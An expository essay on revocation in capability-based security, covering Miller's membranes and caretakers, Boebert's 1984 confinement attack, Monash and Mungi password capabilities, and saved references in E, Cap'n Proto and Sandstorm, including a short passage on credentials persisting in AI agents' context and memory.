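# What revoking a membrane cannot take back: copied credentials, information already read and unwrapped channels

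## How a membrane revokes access, and why it lets data through

In computer security, revocation means taking back access that someone granted earlier. For example, a company might let a contractor read its files for a month and then want the reading to stop. On most systems, each file has a list of the accounts that may open it, and an administrator revokes access by deleting an entry. Capability systems keep no such lists. In them, a program can use a file, a printer or another program only if it holds a capability, which is a reference that both names the thing and gives the right to use it. Anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. This makes sharing easy but revocation awkward, because there is no list to delete anyone from, and the capability may have reached many other holders by the time the first owner wants to take it back.

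A membrane is a way of lending capabilities so that the owner can take them back. It is a wrapper around an object, and it spreads. Every further object that someone reaches through the wrapper comes out wrapped too, and a single switch turns all the wrappers off at once. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has relied on membranes to control how objects from different websites interact, as the programmer ezyang explains in *What is a membrane?*

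By design, membranes let numbers, strings of text and other plain data through without a wrapper. When the owner of a file store revokes a borrower's access, the borrower can no longer use the store, but a password they have already read in one of the files still works.

### Permission and authority

The classic statement of the membrane is in *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis about E, a programming language that enforces capability rules. Miller treats a reference as designating an object, carrying permission to use it, and providing the means of using it. He defines a capability as a reference to anything other than data. No program can forge a capability or type one in.

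Miller's examples use Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice and Bob can be whole user accounts or single programs, since the argument is the same at either scale. Here Carol is a file store that belongs to Alice. Bob can have a reference to Carol only if he had it from the start, created Carol, got it from his own creator, or received it in a message from somebody who already holds references to both of them. So to let Bob use the file store, Alice sends him the reference in a message, which gives him full and permanent access.

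Miller uses "permission" to mean this kind of direct access. Authority is broader and covers every effect Bob can have on Carol, directly or through others. The thesis illustrates the difference with a Unix password file. Alice has permission to write to the file and Bob does not, but Alice writes whatever text Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file without having permission. *Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro, gives the same example for reading, in which Alice may read the file, Bob may not, and Alice sends him copies of the text.

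One can check permissions by looking at who currently holds which references. Authority also depends on what each intermediary will do with the references it holds. Miller considers authority intractable to calculate exactly and settles for upper bounds.

If Alice stops sending Bob copies of the password file, he learns nothing new about it, so in one sense his authority to read it has ended. But he still has every copy she sent before.

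### The caretaker

The membrane developed from a device about thirty years older than Miller's thesis. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, began with the simplest way of sharing, in which one party copies a capability to another. If the first party later wants to grant less, it can send a weaker capability, but the recipient still has the old one and may have passed copies to others. Redell concluded that "privileges once granted can never be revoked."

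He considered searching the recipient's memory and weakening every copy found there. But the recipient might be moving copies during the search, and some might have gone to third parties whom the searcher had no right to inspect. He also considered a flag that forbade all copying, but this made capabilities nearly useless, since passing one to another program is a kind of copying.

A caretaker, a small program that sits between the borrower and the object, avoids the search. The borrower gets a capability for the caretaker, never for the object itself. Redell described this as a standard "escape hatch" and was not very enthusiastic about it. Each access now required an extra call, and the borrower received a different type of object from the one he expected. Worse, in his view, a caretaker only supplied a place to put a policy, and somebody still had to choose the policy.

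In E the whole thing takes a few lines. Alice asks for a caretaker for Carol and receives two objects. The first, carol2, is a forwarder; the second is a gate. Alice gives carol2 to Bob and keeps the gate for herself. Both objects share one variable, which starts out true. When Bob sends carol2 a message, the forwarder looks at the variable. If it is true, the message goes on to Carol and the answer comes back. If it is false, Bob gets an error. The gate can set the variable to false, and back to true if Alice changes her mind. (The version in Miller and Shapiro's paper was final: the revoker erased the forwarder's only reference to Carol.)

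Several researchers had argued that capability systems could not support revocation. Miller and Shapiro replied that these researchers had considered only permissions. By that measure Alice had nothing to revoke, because Bob never had permission to use Carol. He had permission to use carol2, and he still has it after the switch. Alice ended his authority over Carol. Revocation stops future effects along a particular path by changing how a piece of software on that path behaves, and it doesn't remove anything Bob already has.

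A serious weakness of the caretaker is that Alice must be able to trust Carol. Suppose Bob asks the file store, through carol2, for a folder of reports, and the store returns a reference to the folder. The caretaker passes the reference on unchanged, which gives Bob direct permission to use the folder. He can keep using it even after Alice switches the caretaker off.

### The membrane, line by line

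Miller's membrane repairs this by putting the caretaker inside a function that applies itself again to whatever goes through. Put into plainer notation and a little condensed, his code comes to this:

```
make_membrane(target):
    switch = ON

    wrap(x):
        if x is plain data:
            return x
        return a forwarder which, for each message:
            if switch is OFF: raise an error
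            answer = send the message to x,
                     with wrap() applied to each argument
            return wrap(answer)

    gate = object that can set switch to ON or OFF
    return wrap(target), gate
```

The switch comes first, outside everything else. The membrane has only one, and every forwarder the membrane produces checks that switch before doing anything.

The wrapping function first checks whether the thing about to cross the membrane is data. Data passes through unwrapped, so revoking the membrane cannot take it back. A comment in Miller's code explains why the function doesn't wrap it: "Data provides only irrevocable knowledge, so don't bother wrapping it." Anything else gets a forwarder, which is a caretaker that also passes every argument in an incoming message through the wrapping function before the real object receives it, and the answer before the sender gets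 it.

The last two lines create the gate and return it to Alice, together with a wrapped version of the object she started with.

Suppose Alice does this with the file store and gives Bob the result. Bob asks the store for the reports folder. The folder is an object, so it comes back in a forwarder. He asks the folder for a document and gets another forwarder. Then he asks the document for its text, which is a string and reaches him unchanged.

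The membrane also has to wrap the arguments Bob passes in, even though they are his own objects. Suppose Bob registers a listener with the store, an object that the store notifies whenever a file changes. If the listener were unwrapped, the store could send it a direct reference to a folder, and Bob would have access to the folder that bypassed the membrane. Because the listener is wrapped, anything the store sends to it must go through the same wrapping function on the way out. Miller can therefore claim that the membrane, unlike the caretaker, keeps Bob and Carol apart even when both are trying to stay connected.

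The code is a simplification. An object that crosses the membrane and comes back gets a second wrapper, whereas the membranes ezyang describes detect and remove their own wrappers. Miller notes that his version is secure but not yet efficient. He credits the example to Marc Stiegler, a colleague on E. In a comment under ezyang's post, he says he coined the word "membrane" but traces the idea to the design of the KeyKOS and KeySAFE systems, published in 1989. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) reports that researchers have since used OCPL, a logic for capability programs, to prove properties of both the caretaker and a general membrane. There is therefore little reason to doubt the mechanism, and the cases that matter are those in which something escapes a membrane that is working correctly.

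Within one machine, the switch is a variable and changes at once. If Alice, Bob and Carol are on three machines, Alice has to choose where to put the forwarder. If she puts it on her own machine, she can be sure of turning it off, but all of Bob's traffic has to go through her. If she puts it on Carol's machine, the traffic goes directly, but a broken connection can stop her order to disable it from arriving. Miller points out that this failure is dangerous because it leaves Bob with too much access, whereas losing a message that grants access leaves him with too little. His remedy is a gate that turns itself off after losing contact with Alice for longer than a set time, so Bob can overstay by at most that long.

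### Why data needs no permission

Miller lets data through unwrapped because access to it is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited." A program can compute the number 7 without being given it. The same is true of very large numbers, including private keys, so if Alice can work out which number someone's key is, she has the key. Data in this model also never changes, so having a reference to a number is the same as having the number. Wrapping a string would protect only one copy of it, and any other copy would be identical.

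Bob can still learn the text if Alice wraps it in an object that only answers questions about it. Suppose the text is a key of 40 characters, each one of 64 possibilities. Bob asks whether the first character is in the first half of those 64. The membrane lets the answer through because a yes or no is data. Six questions that each halve the possibilities identify one character, so 240 identify the whole key. To prevent this, Alice would have to withhold the answers too, and then Bob could not read the document she lent him to read.

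So the exception for data is hard to avoid. Miller and Shapiro's summary of it, "Data provides only information, not access," is more doubtful, though it is right inside a single capability system. No operation in E turns a number into a reference. Redell had made the same observation about the systems of the 1970s, in which sending someone the bits of a capability was not the same as sending the capability. Unix file descriptors are a familiar example. When a program opens a file, it gets a small number, perhaps 3, which stands for an entry in a table that the system keeps for that program alone. The program can share the number, but in any other program it refers to an entry in a different table, or to nothing.

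Outside the system the sentence fails, and Miller's own example of a piece of data, a private key, is about the worst one for it. A private key is a number that other machines accept as proof of who is calling. Later in the thesis he says as much. Between machines that have no reason to trust one another there is only cryptography to go on, and cryptography tells parties apart by the secrets they know. There, knowing the right bits is having access. (Some capability systems went further and represented all their capabilities as bit strings that are hard to guess.)

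The two statements can both be true if one adds the words "in this system" to the first. Miller wrote, in a different context, that permission "is relative to a frame of reference," while authority is not, and the distinction fits here. The membrane around Alice's file store handles a key to an outside service as forty characters of text, but at that service the key is permission. Bob's authority, meaning what he can actually bring about, increased when he read it.

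### What Bob loses and what he keeps

Suppose one of the documents Bob reads contains notes on the company newsletter, and somebody has pasted an API key for a bulk-mail service into it. An API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to show that it may make them. This one is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for whoever presents it. At noon Alice revokes the membrane.

Bob can no longer list the files, open them or change them. The folders and documents he obtained earlier also stop working, including any he gave to a friend, because each came in a forwarder that depends on the same switch. The store can no longer reach Bob's listener, so if Alice corrects the newsletter notes at one minute past twelve, Bob will not be notified. A plain caretaker would have blocked much less.

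He keeps the text of everything he read. Files he altered before noon stay altered, because revocation does not undo earlier changes. He can also send a mailing in the company's name at five past twelve.

The mailing is an escape of the first kind, through a string that grants access. Alice decided only to let Bob read documents, but one of them contained a key that let him send mail. The membrane was never between Bob and the mail service, so the switch doesn't affect what he does there, but the mail service can still reject the key.

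The notes may also have contained information such as subscribers' names or next year's prices. Bob can remember this information, use it and repeat it to a competitor without going through any service, so there is no one Alice could ask to stop him.

A membrane also has no effect on paths it never wrapped. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005), in *Capability confinement by membranes*, describe the membrane that the E community was then discussing, and they assume that at the outset nobody in one group has direct access to anybody in the other. If Bob was given a bare reference to the reports folder last year, the new membrane does not revoke it. He may also know someone with her own access who is willing to read the files out to him, as in the password file example. Redell discussed a related case, in which one party receives capabilities for the same object from two others. He thought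 that revoking the first grant should leave the second intact, and a well-behaved system will do this even if the person revoking access would prefer otherwise. Miller also sets aside, in a footnote, covert and side channels such as timing, which carry information although nobody designed them to.

In practice, one escape can lead to another. Bob may use the key to fetch information, or learn from a document that an old path is still open. The distinction still matters because Alice has to respond to each escape differently. If Bob has copied the key, she needs the mail service to act, and if a path is still open, she has to find and close it. She has no certain remedy for the subscribers' names, though a contract or a court may help.

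### When a copied string keeps working

After the membrane is revoked, a copied key still gives access if someone has a copy, that holder can reach the issuer by a route that bypasses the membrane, and the issuer still accepts the key. The issuer is the service that created the key and decides whether to accept it. All three conditions are necessary, though this is an analysis of the example and not a theorem from the capability literature.

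The first condition is the hardest for Alice to break. The holder could be Bob, a log file, a backup, or anyone to whom Bob forwarded the notes. Redell doubted that anyone could find every copy of a capability, even in systems whose kernel could tell capabilities from other data. A key in a text file is harder to find because it looks like any other text. If Bob splits it in two or writes it backwards, a search for the original string will miss it.

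Software agents built on language models meet this condition almost by default. The model works from its context, the text it receives at each step. The software around the model is called the harness, and it "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results," in the words of the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, developers commonly assume that every tool result should go back into the context. If Bob is such an agent, reading the newsletter notes puts the key into his context, and from there it can get into summaries and saved memories.

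*ClawMMU* (2026), a design for the memory of such agents, addresses the problem that copies end up in caches, search indexes and checkpoints where the harness cannot easily find and delete them. It checks copies when they are used, so the system does not have to find them. Every page of memory has a counter, which goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the page. When the system derives new memory from old, it records the current counters of all the pages that went into it, directly or indirectly. When the agent later tries to use the derived memory, the system compares the recorded counters with the current ones, and a lower recorded counter shows that a source has since been revoked or corrected. The current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint does not make revoked material usable again. This seems a sensible way round the first condition,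 as long as every use of the memory goes through a system that makes the comparison. It does not cover a key that the agent has already emailed, because the recipient's copy has no counter.

Whoever controls Bob's connections can keep the second condition from being met. If Bob could reach the mail service only through an object that Alice had also put behind the membrane, the switch would have cut off that route too, and the key would be useless to him even though he still had it. But anyone he had already sent the key to could still use it if they had an ordinary internet connection. Alice would therefore have to know who has the key and cut off each holder's route separately.

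The issuer controls the third condition, and the number of copies makes no difference. In the procedure usually called rotation, the issuer creates a new key and refuses the old one from then on. Redell described a similar procedure inside an operating system. The owner of an object could have the system change the object's internal identifier, which invalidated every outstanding capability for it, and the system gave the owner a new capability. Redell found this efficient but far too indiscriminate, because it took access away from all the other holders along with the one the owner had stopped trusting. Alice has the same problem with the mail service. If the newsletter program and the accounts department use the key that Bob copied, they lose access when he does, until she gives each of them the new key.

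## Boebert's 1984 attack: when a capability can be copied as data

A membrane lets plain data through unwrapped. Inside a single system, this is safe only if no capability is plain data. In some systems, a capability is a value in memory that a program can write into a document. Bob could then read a capability for the reports folder as easily as he read the mail key. It would reach him without a forwarder, so Alice's switch would not affect it.

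In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert described an attack that depends on copying a capability as data. He used it to argue that a computer relying on capabilities alone could not stop programs from leaking secrets, which is a separate question from revocation. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), credit the argument with a tremendous influence on later research, but they think it proves much less than people assumed.

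### The attack

Boebert used two rules from military secrecy. Each program has a clearance, and each piece of storage has a classification. Under the Simple Security Property, a program may read only at or below its own level. Under the *-Property (pronounced "star property"), it may write only at or above its own level. A clerk can therefore write into a secret file, but a general can't write into a public one, because the general's program may have read secrets and whatever it writes may contain them. Together, the two rules allow information to move up but not down.

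The example has two memory segments, Low and High, and two programs. Miller and his co-authors call the low-level program Alice and the high-level program Bob. A trusted component, the oracle, has a record of all the levels and hands out capabilities, each consisting of a reference to a segment and a mode, read or write. Alice gets capabilities to read Low, write Low and write High. Bob gets capabilities to read High, write High and read Low. These grants follow both rules exactly.

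1. Alice writes her write-Low capability into the Low segment, where she is free to write whatever she likes.
2. Bob reads Low, as his clearance allows, and now has a copy of the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and uses the copied capability to write it into Low.
4. Alice reads the secret.

Only step 3 breaks a rule, and the machine cannot detect it. By Boebert's definition, capabilities alone control access on this machine, and Bob holds a genuine one. The oracle gave it to Alice because of her level, but the capability contains no record of who it was for.

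The same leak can happen even if Bob's user is loyal. Karger (1988), in *Improving security and performance for capability systems*, describes it happening through a Trojan horse, a useful program with hostile code hidden in it. Suppose an officer runs someone else's program to analyse missile trajectories on secret data. The hidden code needs a capability to write to some low-level file, which may be built in or picked up from any publicly readable place. It copies the secret data into that file, and an accomplice without clearance collects it later. Karger points out that leaving such a capability in a public place breaks no security rule.

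### Keeping capabilities apart from data

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack succeeds against the machine in the example. They object to extending this result to capability systems in general, because the argument assumes that a program can send a capability anywhere it can send data. In most capability systems it can't. The operating systems KeyKOS and EROS and the language E are partitioned systems, in which the kernel or the language runtime keeps capabilities apart from data. Reading a capability is a different operation from reading a number, and a program may have the right to do one without the other.

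Miller and colleagues repair Boebert's example by separating the right to read data from the right to read capabilities, and they divide write rights the same way. The oracle hands out both kinds of right within a level, but only data rights between levels. Alice can still store her write-Low capability in Low, but Bob can read only data there, so he can't retrieve it. Bob's only right over lower levels is to read data, and Alice's only right over higher levels is to write data, so both security rules hold. Capabilities are still the only control on access, so the repaired machine meets Boebert's own definition. Miller and colleagues also cite a formal verification that any capability system can enforce these rules if it controls data and capability transfers independently.

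There are several ways to build the partition. Vochteloo (1998) explains in *Design, Implementation and Performance of Protection in the Mungi Single Address Space* that the Cambridge CAP computer kept data and capabilities in separate memory segments. IBM's System/38 let programs store capabilities anywhere in memory and used a tag bit to prevent forgery. The tag would not have stopped Boebert's attack, though, because the attack involves no forgery. A system also has to control where genuine capabilities go. Karger notes that System/38 users could create pointers that carried their own access rights, store them and pass them on, and that IBM's manuals recommended avoiding such pointers for this reason.

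Karger preferred to let capabilities travel and to check them when they are used. In his design, every program has a label with its level, and the security kernel compares that level with the object's before the program can use a capability. Bob can still copy Alice's capability, but when he tries to write to Low, the kernel blocks him because a high-level program would be writing to a lower level.

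Miller and colleagues count this among attempts to "fix problems that do not exist." They have some fun with Karger, who opens a chapter by calling the inability to confine programs fundamental to capability systems and reports eight pages later that KeyKOS confines them. (KeyKOS did it with "factories," which create a new instance of a program and provide a way to check that it holds only the capabilities it should. Karger complained about the speed. A high-level program that wanted low-level information had to go through a trusted filter, at a cost of two calls and two returns, where his own design needed only an ordinary memory read.)

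The dismissal seems too quick. A partitioned system doesn't need Karger's check to stop Boebert's attack, but the check works however the copy reached Bob. It also still works after a capability has leaked, whereas a partition is useless once the capability is out in a form that anyone can copy.

Boebert's result is therefore correct wherever moving data also moves capabilities. EROS keeps data and capabilities separate, but email and language model contexts do not. In a model's context, a password arrives as the same kind of text as everything else.

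### Capabilities as keys

Miller and colleagues suspect that an analogy helped persuade people that all capability systems were open to this attack. In this analogy, which they call the capabilities-as-keys model, every resource is behind a locked door. People carry keys, which they can copy and give to anyone. To get in, a person chooses a door and a key that fits it. As in a real capability system, nobody can forge a key.

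The analogy leaves out a requirement that the paper calls Property F, or "access-controlled delegation channels." A system has Property F if Alice can pass Bob a capability only when a capability already connects them, as in E. Confinement then depends on the graph of references. If no chain of references joins a group of programs to the rest of the system, no capability can pass in or out of the group. With keys, Alice can give a copy to a stranger on the street, so checking who is connected to whom gives no assurance, and Miller and colleagues grant that confinement fails in this model.

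"Capability Myths Demolished" makes the same concession about revocation, for a different reason. The caretaker works because it is both an object that Bob can use and a program that can use Carol. This depends on what the paper calls Property E, the requirement that resources can also hold capabilities. A door can't hold a key to another door, so nobody can build a caretaker out of doors and keys.

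The concession about revocation goes further than it needs to. A landlord who can't get his keys back can change the lock, and a mail service does the same when it rotates an API key. The key model rules out placing a forwarder between the key holder and the door, but the door's owner can still refuse a key. The claim about confinement is right, because a new lock doesn't control whom people give the new keys to.

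Miller and colleagues' real example of the model is SPKI, a system of signed certificates that each name a resource and the kind of access granted. A holder may give a copy of a certificate to anyone. In principle, a program could act as a caretaker by accepting some certificates and holding others, but Miller and colleagues had not heard of anyone doing this.

API keys fit the model closely, except that the model assumes nobody can steal a key. People do steal API keys, so in this respect the keys are less safe than the model implies.

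### Why some designers chose bit strings

A password capability is a capability in the form of a hard-to-guess bit string. The idea came from a project that Chris Wallace, Mark Anderson and Ronald Pose began at Monash University in Melbourne in 1982. According to Monash University's *WalNUT Password Capability System Research Project*, they wanted to let people share data in a controlled way wherever it was physically stored, in one global memory that could extend across the world. The system was running by 1990. Pose (2001), in *Password-capabilities*, reports that other research groups later based various operating systems on the technique.

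A Monash capability consists of two 64-bit numbers, the name of an object and a random password for it. The system accepts a valid pair from a program regardless of how the program obtained it. Guessing a password is impractical because it would take about 290,000 years on average at a million tries a second. The real danger is copying, since the design, according to Karger, relies on holders never letting a capability appear where unauthorised people can read it.

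Amoeba, an operating system for networks of computers, represented capabilities as bit strings because all its programs communicated by sending messages to numbered ports. Vochteloo lists four fields in each capability: the server's port, the object, the rights granted and a large random number. In one version, the server encrypted the rights and the random number together before handing out the capability. When the capability came back, the server decrypted these two fields and accepted the rights as genuine if the random number matched the original.

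Vochteloo, Russell and Heiser (1993), in *Capability-Based Protection in the Mungi Operating System*, explain their choice most fully. In Mungi, programs on all machines share a single range of memory addresses, and the designers wanted sharing to be as easy as passing an address. They rejected tagged capabilities because these need special hardware, and partitioned ones because programs could no longer keep pointers wherever they liked. A Mungi capability is a 64-bit address with a password of at least 64 bits, and programs can store it in any data structure. The designers of an earlier system, Eden, had similar reasons for giving programs their own copies of their capabilities. A program could inspect a capability without calling the kernel, compare two directly, and copy one like any other variable, although Boebert's attack depends on this ability to copy.

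Bit strings make one kind of revocation easier. Mungi keeps a table of the valid passwords for each object, and an object can have several. Alice can create a password just for Bob and later have the system delete it, which stops every copy from working. Programs with other passwords are unaffected, which was not so when Redell changed an object's identifier. But Alice has to give out separate passwords in advance.

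Mungi also lets a program weaken a capability without asking anyone. The program applies a public one-way function to a read-write password and gets a read-only password, from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Only an owner can add new passwords, because otherwise Bob could add another for himself before Alice deleted the one he had. The Monash system arranged an object's passwords in a tree, and deleting one also deleted all those below it.

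None of this stops Boebert's attack. Alice can write the password for Low into Low, and Bob can read it there. Alice is not trying to revoke anything, and the system can't distinguish Bob's copy from hers.

### The Monash lockword

The Monash designers dealt with this by making the same string work for some programs and not others. Their method uses exclusive or (XOR), which compares two bit strings position by position and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Applying XOR twice with the same string restores the original.

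Every process, or running program, has a lockword, which the operating system stores and the process can't see. When a process presents a capability, the system combines the capability's password with the lockword by XOR and checks the result. For most processes the lockword is all zeros, which leaves the password unchanged.

A parent confines a program by starting it with a secret value called a lockword. Before giving the program a capability, the parent combines the capability's password with the lockword. When the program uses the capability, the lockword cancels that change and the capability works. A password from any other source hasn't been combined with the lockword, so the lockword scrambles it.

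This paragraph applies the method to Boebert's example, with 4-bit passwords instead of 64-bit ones. Bob is the confined child, and his parent has an all-zero lockword. The parent wants to let him write to High but not to Low.

```
Bob's lockword, chosen by his parent     0110
real password for writing to High        1011
real password for writing to Low         0101

parent gives Bob      1011 XOR 0110  =  1101
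Bob presents 1101:    1101 XOR 0110  =  1011   accepted for High

Alice leaves 0101 in the Low segment, and Bob reads it
Bob presents 0101:    0101 XOR 0110  =  0011   refused for Low
```

The string 1101 is also useless to anyone with a different lockword, so Bob can't pass it on as it stands. He can't escape his lockword by starting a child either, because the system combines it with whatever lock value he chooses for the child. To give the child an all-zero lockword, he would have to know his own.

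Karger reports that the system treats only write passwords this way, while Vochteloo reports that it treats all capabilities this way and gives the lockword's length as 63 bits. Protecting only write passwords is enough to stop leaks into unapproved files, but it lets a confined program read anything for which it finds a password.

The arithmetic has a weakness. Suppose Alice also leaves the real password for High, 1011, in the Low segment. Bob already has the altered version, 1101, and combining the two gives him his lockword, 0110. He can now combine 0101 with 0110 to get 0011, present that, and write to Low. The parent could prevent this by ensuring that Alice and Bob never have the same password for the same segment, but the formulas don't require this.

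Pose and Dan Mossop later re-examined the system and reported in *Information Leakage and Capability Forgery in a Capability-Based Operating System Kernel* (2006) that its security mechanisms leak information an attacker can use. Lopriore's *Password capabilities revisited* proposes giving each application a cryptographic key and encrypting its password capabilities with that key. This should fix the weakness in the arithmetic, since good ciphers protect the key even from someone who has both the plain and the encrypted text.

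Karger's more basic objection was that, to enforce levels of secrecy, the parent would have to start every untrusted program itself and check the levels each time it passed on a capability. He argued that lockwords would be unnecessary if the operating system made the same check when a program used the capability.

Miller and colleagues list the Monash system as having all seven properties they define, including Property F. This is generous, because an ordinary Monash process, with its lockword of zeros, can use a password it received from anyone or found anywhere. Only deliberately confined programs are limited to the capabilities their parents gave them.

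### Keys and local indexes

A Unix file descriptor number also works for one program and not for others, and it does so without any secret. Miller and Shapiro illustrate this with two commands that both copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The first command gives the program `cp` two file names. A name carries no permission, so `cp` has to open the files itself, which requires access to every file the user might name. In the second command, the user's shell opens both files and gives the program `cat` two descriptors, numbered 0 and 1. `cat` needs no other access for the job, although in practice Unix also runs it with the rest of the user's authority.

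Suppose `cat` prints its descriptor number, 1, in a log, and a Mungi program prints one of its capabilities there. Anyone with the log can copy both. The descriptor number is a local index, so it gives a stranger no access to `bar.txt`. But a stranger on the same Mungi system can open the object by presenting the copied capability, because Mungi checks the password it contains.

A program shares a descriptor by sending it through a socket, a Unix communication channel, and the kernel creates an entry in the receiver's table. Miller and colleagues call descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. They note one difference: an access control list determines who may use the socket, so working out where a descriptor could end up requires examining those lists as well.

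A local index prevents the theft of a permission but not its misuse. A stranger who can't use descriptor 1 may still be able to get `cat` to write to it. Miller and colleagues retell a well-known case, the confused deputy, in which a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without access to that file names it as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

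A local index also works only while the table behind it exists. A Unix program's table disappears when the program ends, so a descriptor number saved on disk is useless after that, and it is useless at any time on another machine with a different kernel. A reference that has to survive a restart or cross a network needs a form that the receiving system can check. Even E, which keeps capabilities strictly apart from data inside one machine, uses long secret numbers called Swiss numbers for this purpose.

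## Saved references in E, Cap'n Proto and Sandstorm

An E program runs in a vat, which is roughly a process full of objects, and every object belongs to exactly one vat. When a vat first gives another vat a reference to one of its objects, it picks a Swiss number to identify that object. Nobody can feasibly guess the number, so nobody outside the vat can forge a reference to the object. When the connection between two vats fails, all the references that ran over it break permanently. When a vat crashes, it restarts from its last checkpoint on disk, and any references its objects held to objects in other vats come back broken.

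Miller therefore describes a second kind of reference in E, the offline capability. It can't carry messages, but a program can use it to get a new reference that can. It is either an object called a SturdyRef or a string that starts with "captp://". Later systems have their own versions, and "saved reference" here means any of these, including E's.

A reference saved as a string is plain data, so a membrane lets it through. If Bob reads one for the reports folder, he may be able to turn it into an unwrapped reference that Alice's switch doesn't affect. That depends on who is allowed to turn references into strings and back, and on whether anyone can cancel the string afterwards.

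### What a captp address contains

A captp string has three parts. The first identifies the vat that holds the object. It is a fingerprint, or short digest, of the public key from the pair that the vat generated when it was created. The second is a list of network addresses where the vat might be. The third is the object's Swiss number, a large random number named after the popular idea that knowing the number of a Swiss bank account is enough to get at the money.

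Suppose Carol, the file store, is in a vat on an office server, and Bob's vat has a captp string for her. Bob's vat tries the addresses in turn. It requests a public key from whatever answers and compares the key with the fingerprint. The answering vat must then prove that it has the matching private key, and the two vats agree on a key to encrypt their later messages. Bob's vat sends the Swiss number only after these steps, because an impostor at one of the addresses could keep and use a number sent earlier. The office vat looks up the number and finds Carol, and Bob then has a working reference to her.

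The office vat admits Bob because he knows the number, without learning who he is, just as the Monash system admitted anyone with a valid password capability. The format is still in use. *Module Capnp_rpc.Sturdy_ref*, the documentation for a current OCaml library, lists the same three parts.

Objects inside a vat normally hold references and don't see Swiss numbers, which the vat keeps in its own tables. An object that wants a captp string for Carol must already have a reference to her, and must ask its vat to write the string out. An object that has a string must ask its vat to redeem it. Miller adds that in both cases the object must be "adequately authorized." In a language where authority comes only through references, this means that somebody must have given the object access to the service that does the conversion. Redeeming a string is therefore an exception to the rule that no operation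 in E turns a number into a reference, but it requires a capability that Alice can withhold when she starts a program.

### Whether the membrane still keeps Bob and Carol apart

Miller claims that a membrane separates Bob and Carol even if both are trying to stay connected. Suppose somebody has tampered with the file store's code so that both are trying, and that each can turn references into strings and strings back into references.

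1. Bob asks Carol, through the membrane, for the text of a document.
2. Carol gets a captp string for herself from her vat and returns it as the text.
3. The string is data, so the membrane passes it on unchanged.
4. Bob redeems the string and has a direct reference to Carol.

When Alice turns off the switch, all the forwarders stop working, but Bob can still use Carol. Searching the text for "captp://" would not help Alice much, since Carol could send the string backwards or as a list of numbers.

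Bob and Carol need only one power each. Carol can write out a string and Bob can redeem it, or Bob can write out a string for his listener and Carol can redeem it, then send the listener a reference to herself with no membrane in between. Alice can block both routes by denying Bob both powers, or by denying both of them the power to redeem. She also has to make sure that neither can reach another object that would write or redeem strings for them.

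Miller's claim therefore needs a condition, and he states most of it in a later chapter of his thesis, where he limits his model to operating systems and languages in which all the parties rely on the same platform. On such a platform Alice can withhold the power to convert, and the claim is right. If Bob runs on his own machine, she can't withhold that power, because whoever controls the machine can alter the vat software and read the Swiss numbers in its memory. Miller advises treating a suspect vat and everything in it as a single party. He concludes that between machines that don't rely on one another, any channel that carries bits can also carry permissions, so nobody can prevent Boebert's attack there.

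He describes a system that did somewhat better, Hewlett-Packard's Client Utility, which tied the bits of a capability to the channel they arrived on. If that channel was a physical wire, a stranger who had copied the bits but couldn't send on the wire couldn't use them.

In E, whoever makes a saved reference can have it expire on a chosen date, lapse at the vat's next crash, or last until someone cancels it. After it is cancelled, no new caller can use any copy of the string, because the vat no longer links the Swiss number to the object. Until then the vat has to keep the object, since it can't detect whether somebody still has the string on a piece of paper. This doesn't help Alice much, because Carol made the string and chose its terms, and turning off the membrane doesn't cancel it.

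### Sealing a saved reference to one owner

Bob and Carol were cooperating, but a stored string can also reach someone neither of them meant to give it to. Lemmer Webber (2019), in *non-bearer/swissNum sturdyrefs*, a discussion on a capabilities mailing list, considers what happens after a break-in. The operators can restore the machine from a backup, but the attacker still knows the Swiss numbers that were on it. The operators can cancel all those numbers, but that also cuts off everyone who was using them properly. The machine probably also held strings for objects on other machines, and the attacker can now use those too.

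Lemmer Webber proposed giving each saved reference its own key pair. The vat would keep the public key, and the holder would sign a fresh random value with the private key at every use, so a thief who copied the vat's records would get only public keys. Neil Madden replied that the vat could store just a hash of each Swiss number. When a caller presents a number, the vat hashes it and looks for a match. Nobody can feasibly recover a large random number from its hash. Both schemes protect the issuing vat well, but the holder still has to store a working secret.

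Cap'n Proto, a protocol that lets programs call one another's objects over a network, can stop a thief from using a saved reference stolen from its holder. Its designers developed it as part of Sandstorm, a platform for running web applications. Sandstorm's *persistent.capnp* (2014) defines saved references. A program calls `save()` on a capability to get a saved reference, and can name an owner in a field called `sealFor`. If it does, a caller must prove to the host that it is that owner before restoring the capability. Administrators then don't have to revoke every saved reference if an attacker briefly sees a database full of them.

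The file's comments warn against using a bare public key as the owner's identity. A thief who copies the references may well copy the private key from the same disk, and the references would then be sealed to a key the thief has. The comments suggest using a lasting name, such as a domain name, with a separate table listing each name's current key. After a theft, the owner gets a new key and people update the table, but the saved references don't need to change.

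An owner in this scheme is usually whoever runs the machines where the references are stored, not each program on them. According to the comments, untrusted code on those machines should never have access to the strings. A system may also let a program leave the owner blank, in which case anyone can restore the reference.

Sealing would not have stopped Bob and Carol, because the caller of `save()` names the owner and Carol could have sealed the string to Bob. Sealing can stop two cooperating programs only if the platform chooses the owner for them, as Sandstorm does.

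Designers still propose strings that anyone can use. OCapN is a current suite of protocols that carries on from E's. *Planning out OCapN URIs* (Lemmer Webber, 2021) plans addresses for it, including certificates that need a key and certificates packaged with their key. Anyone who copies one of these packages can use it, just like a captp string.

### A Sandstorm token from saving to refusal

Sandstorm runs each piece of a user's work, such as a document or a calendar, in a separate container called a grain. Each grain starts out isolated, and a program called its supervisor handles its interactions with the rest of the system. According to Varda (2014), in *Cap'n Proto 0.5, and how it is central to Sandstorm*, because the platform has a record of every reference an app holds, it would be able to show users these connections and let them revoke any they no longer want.

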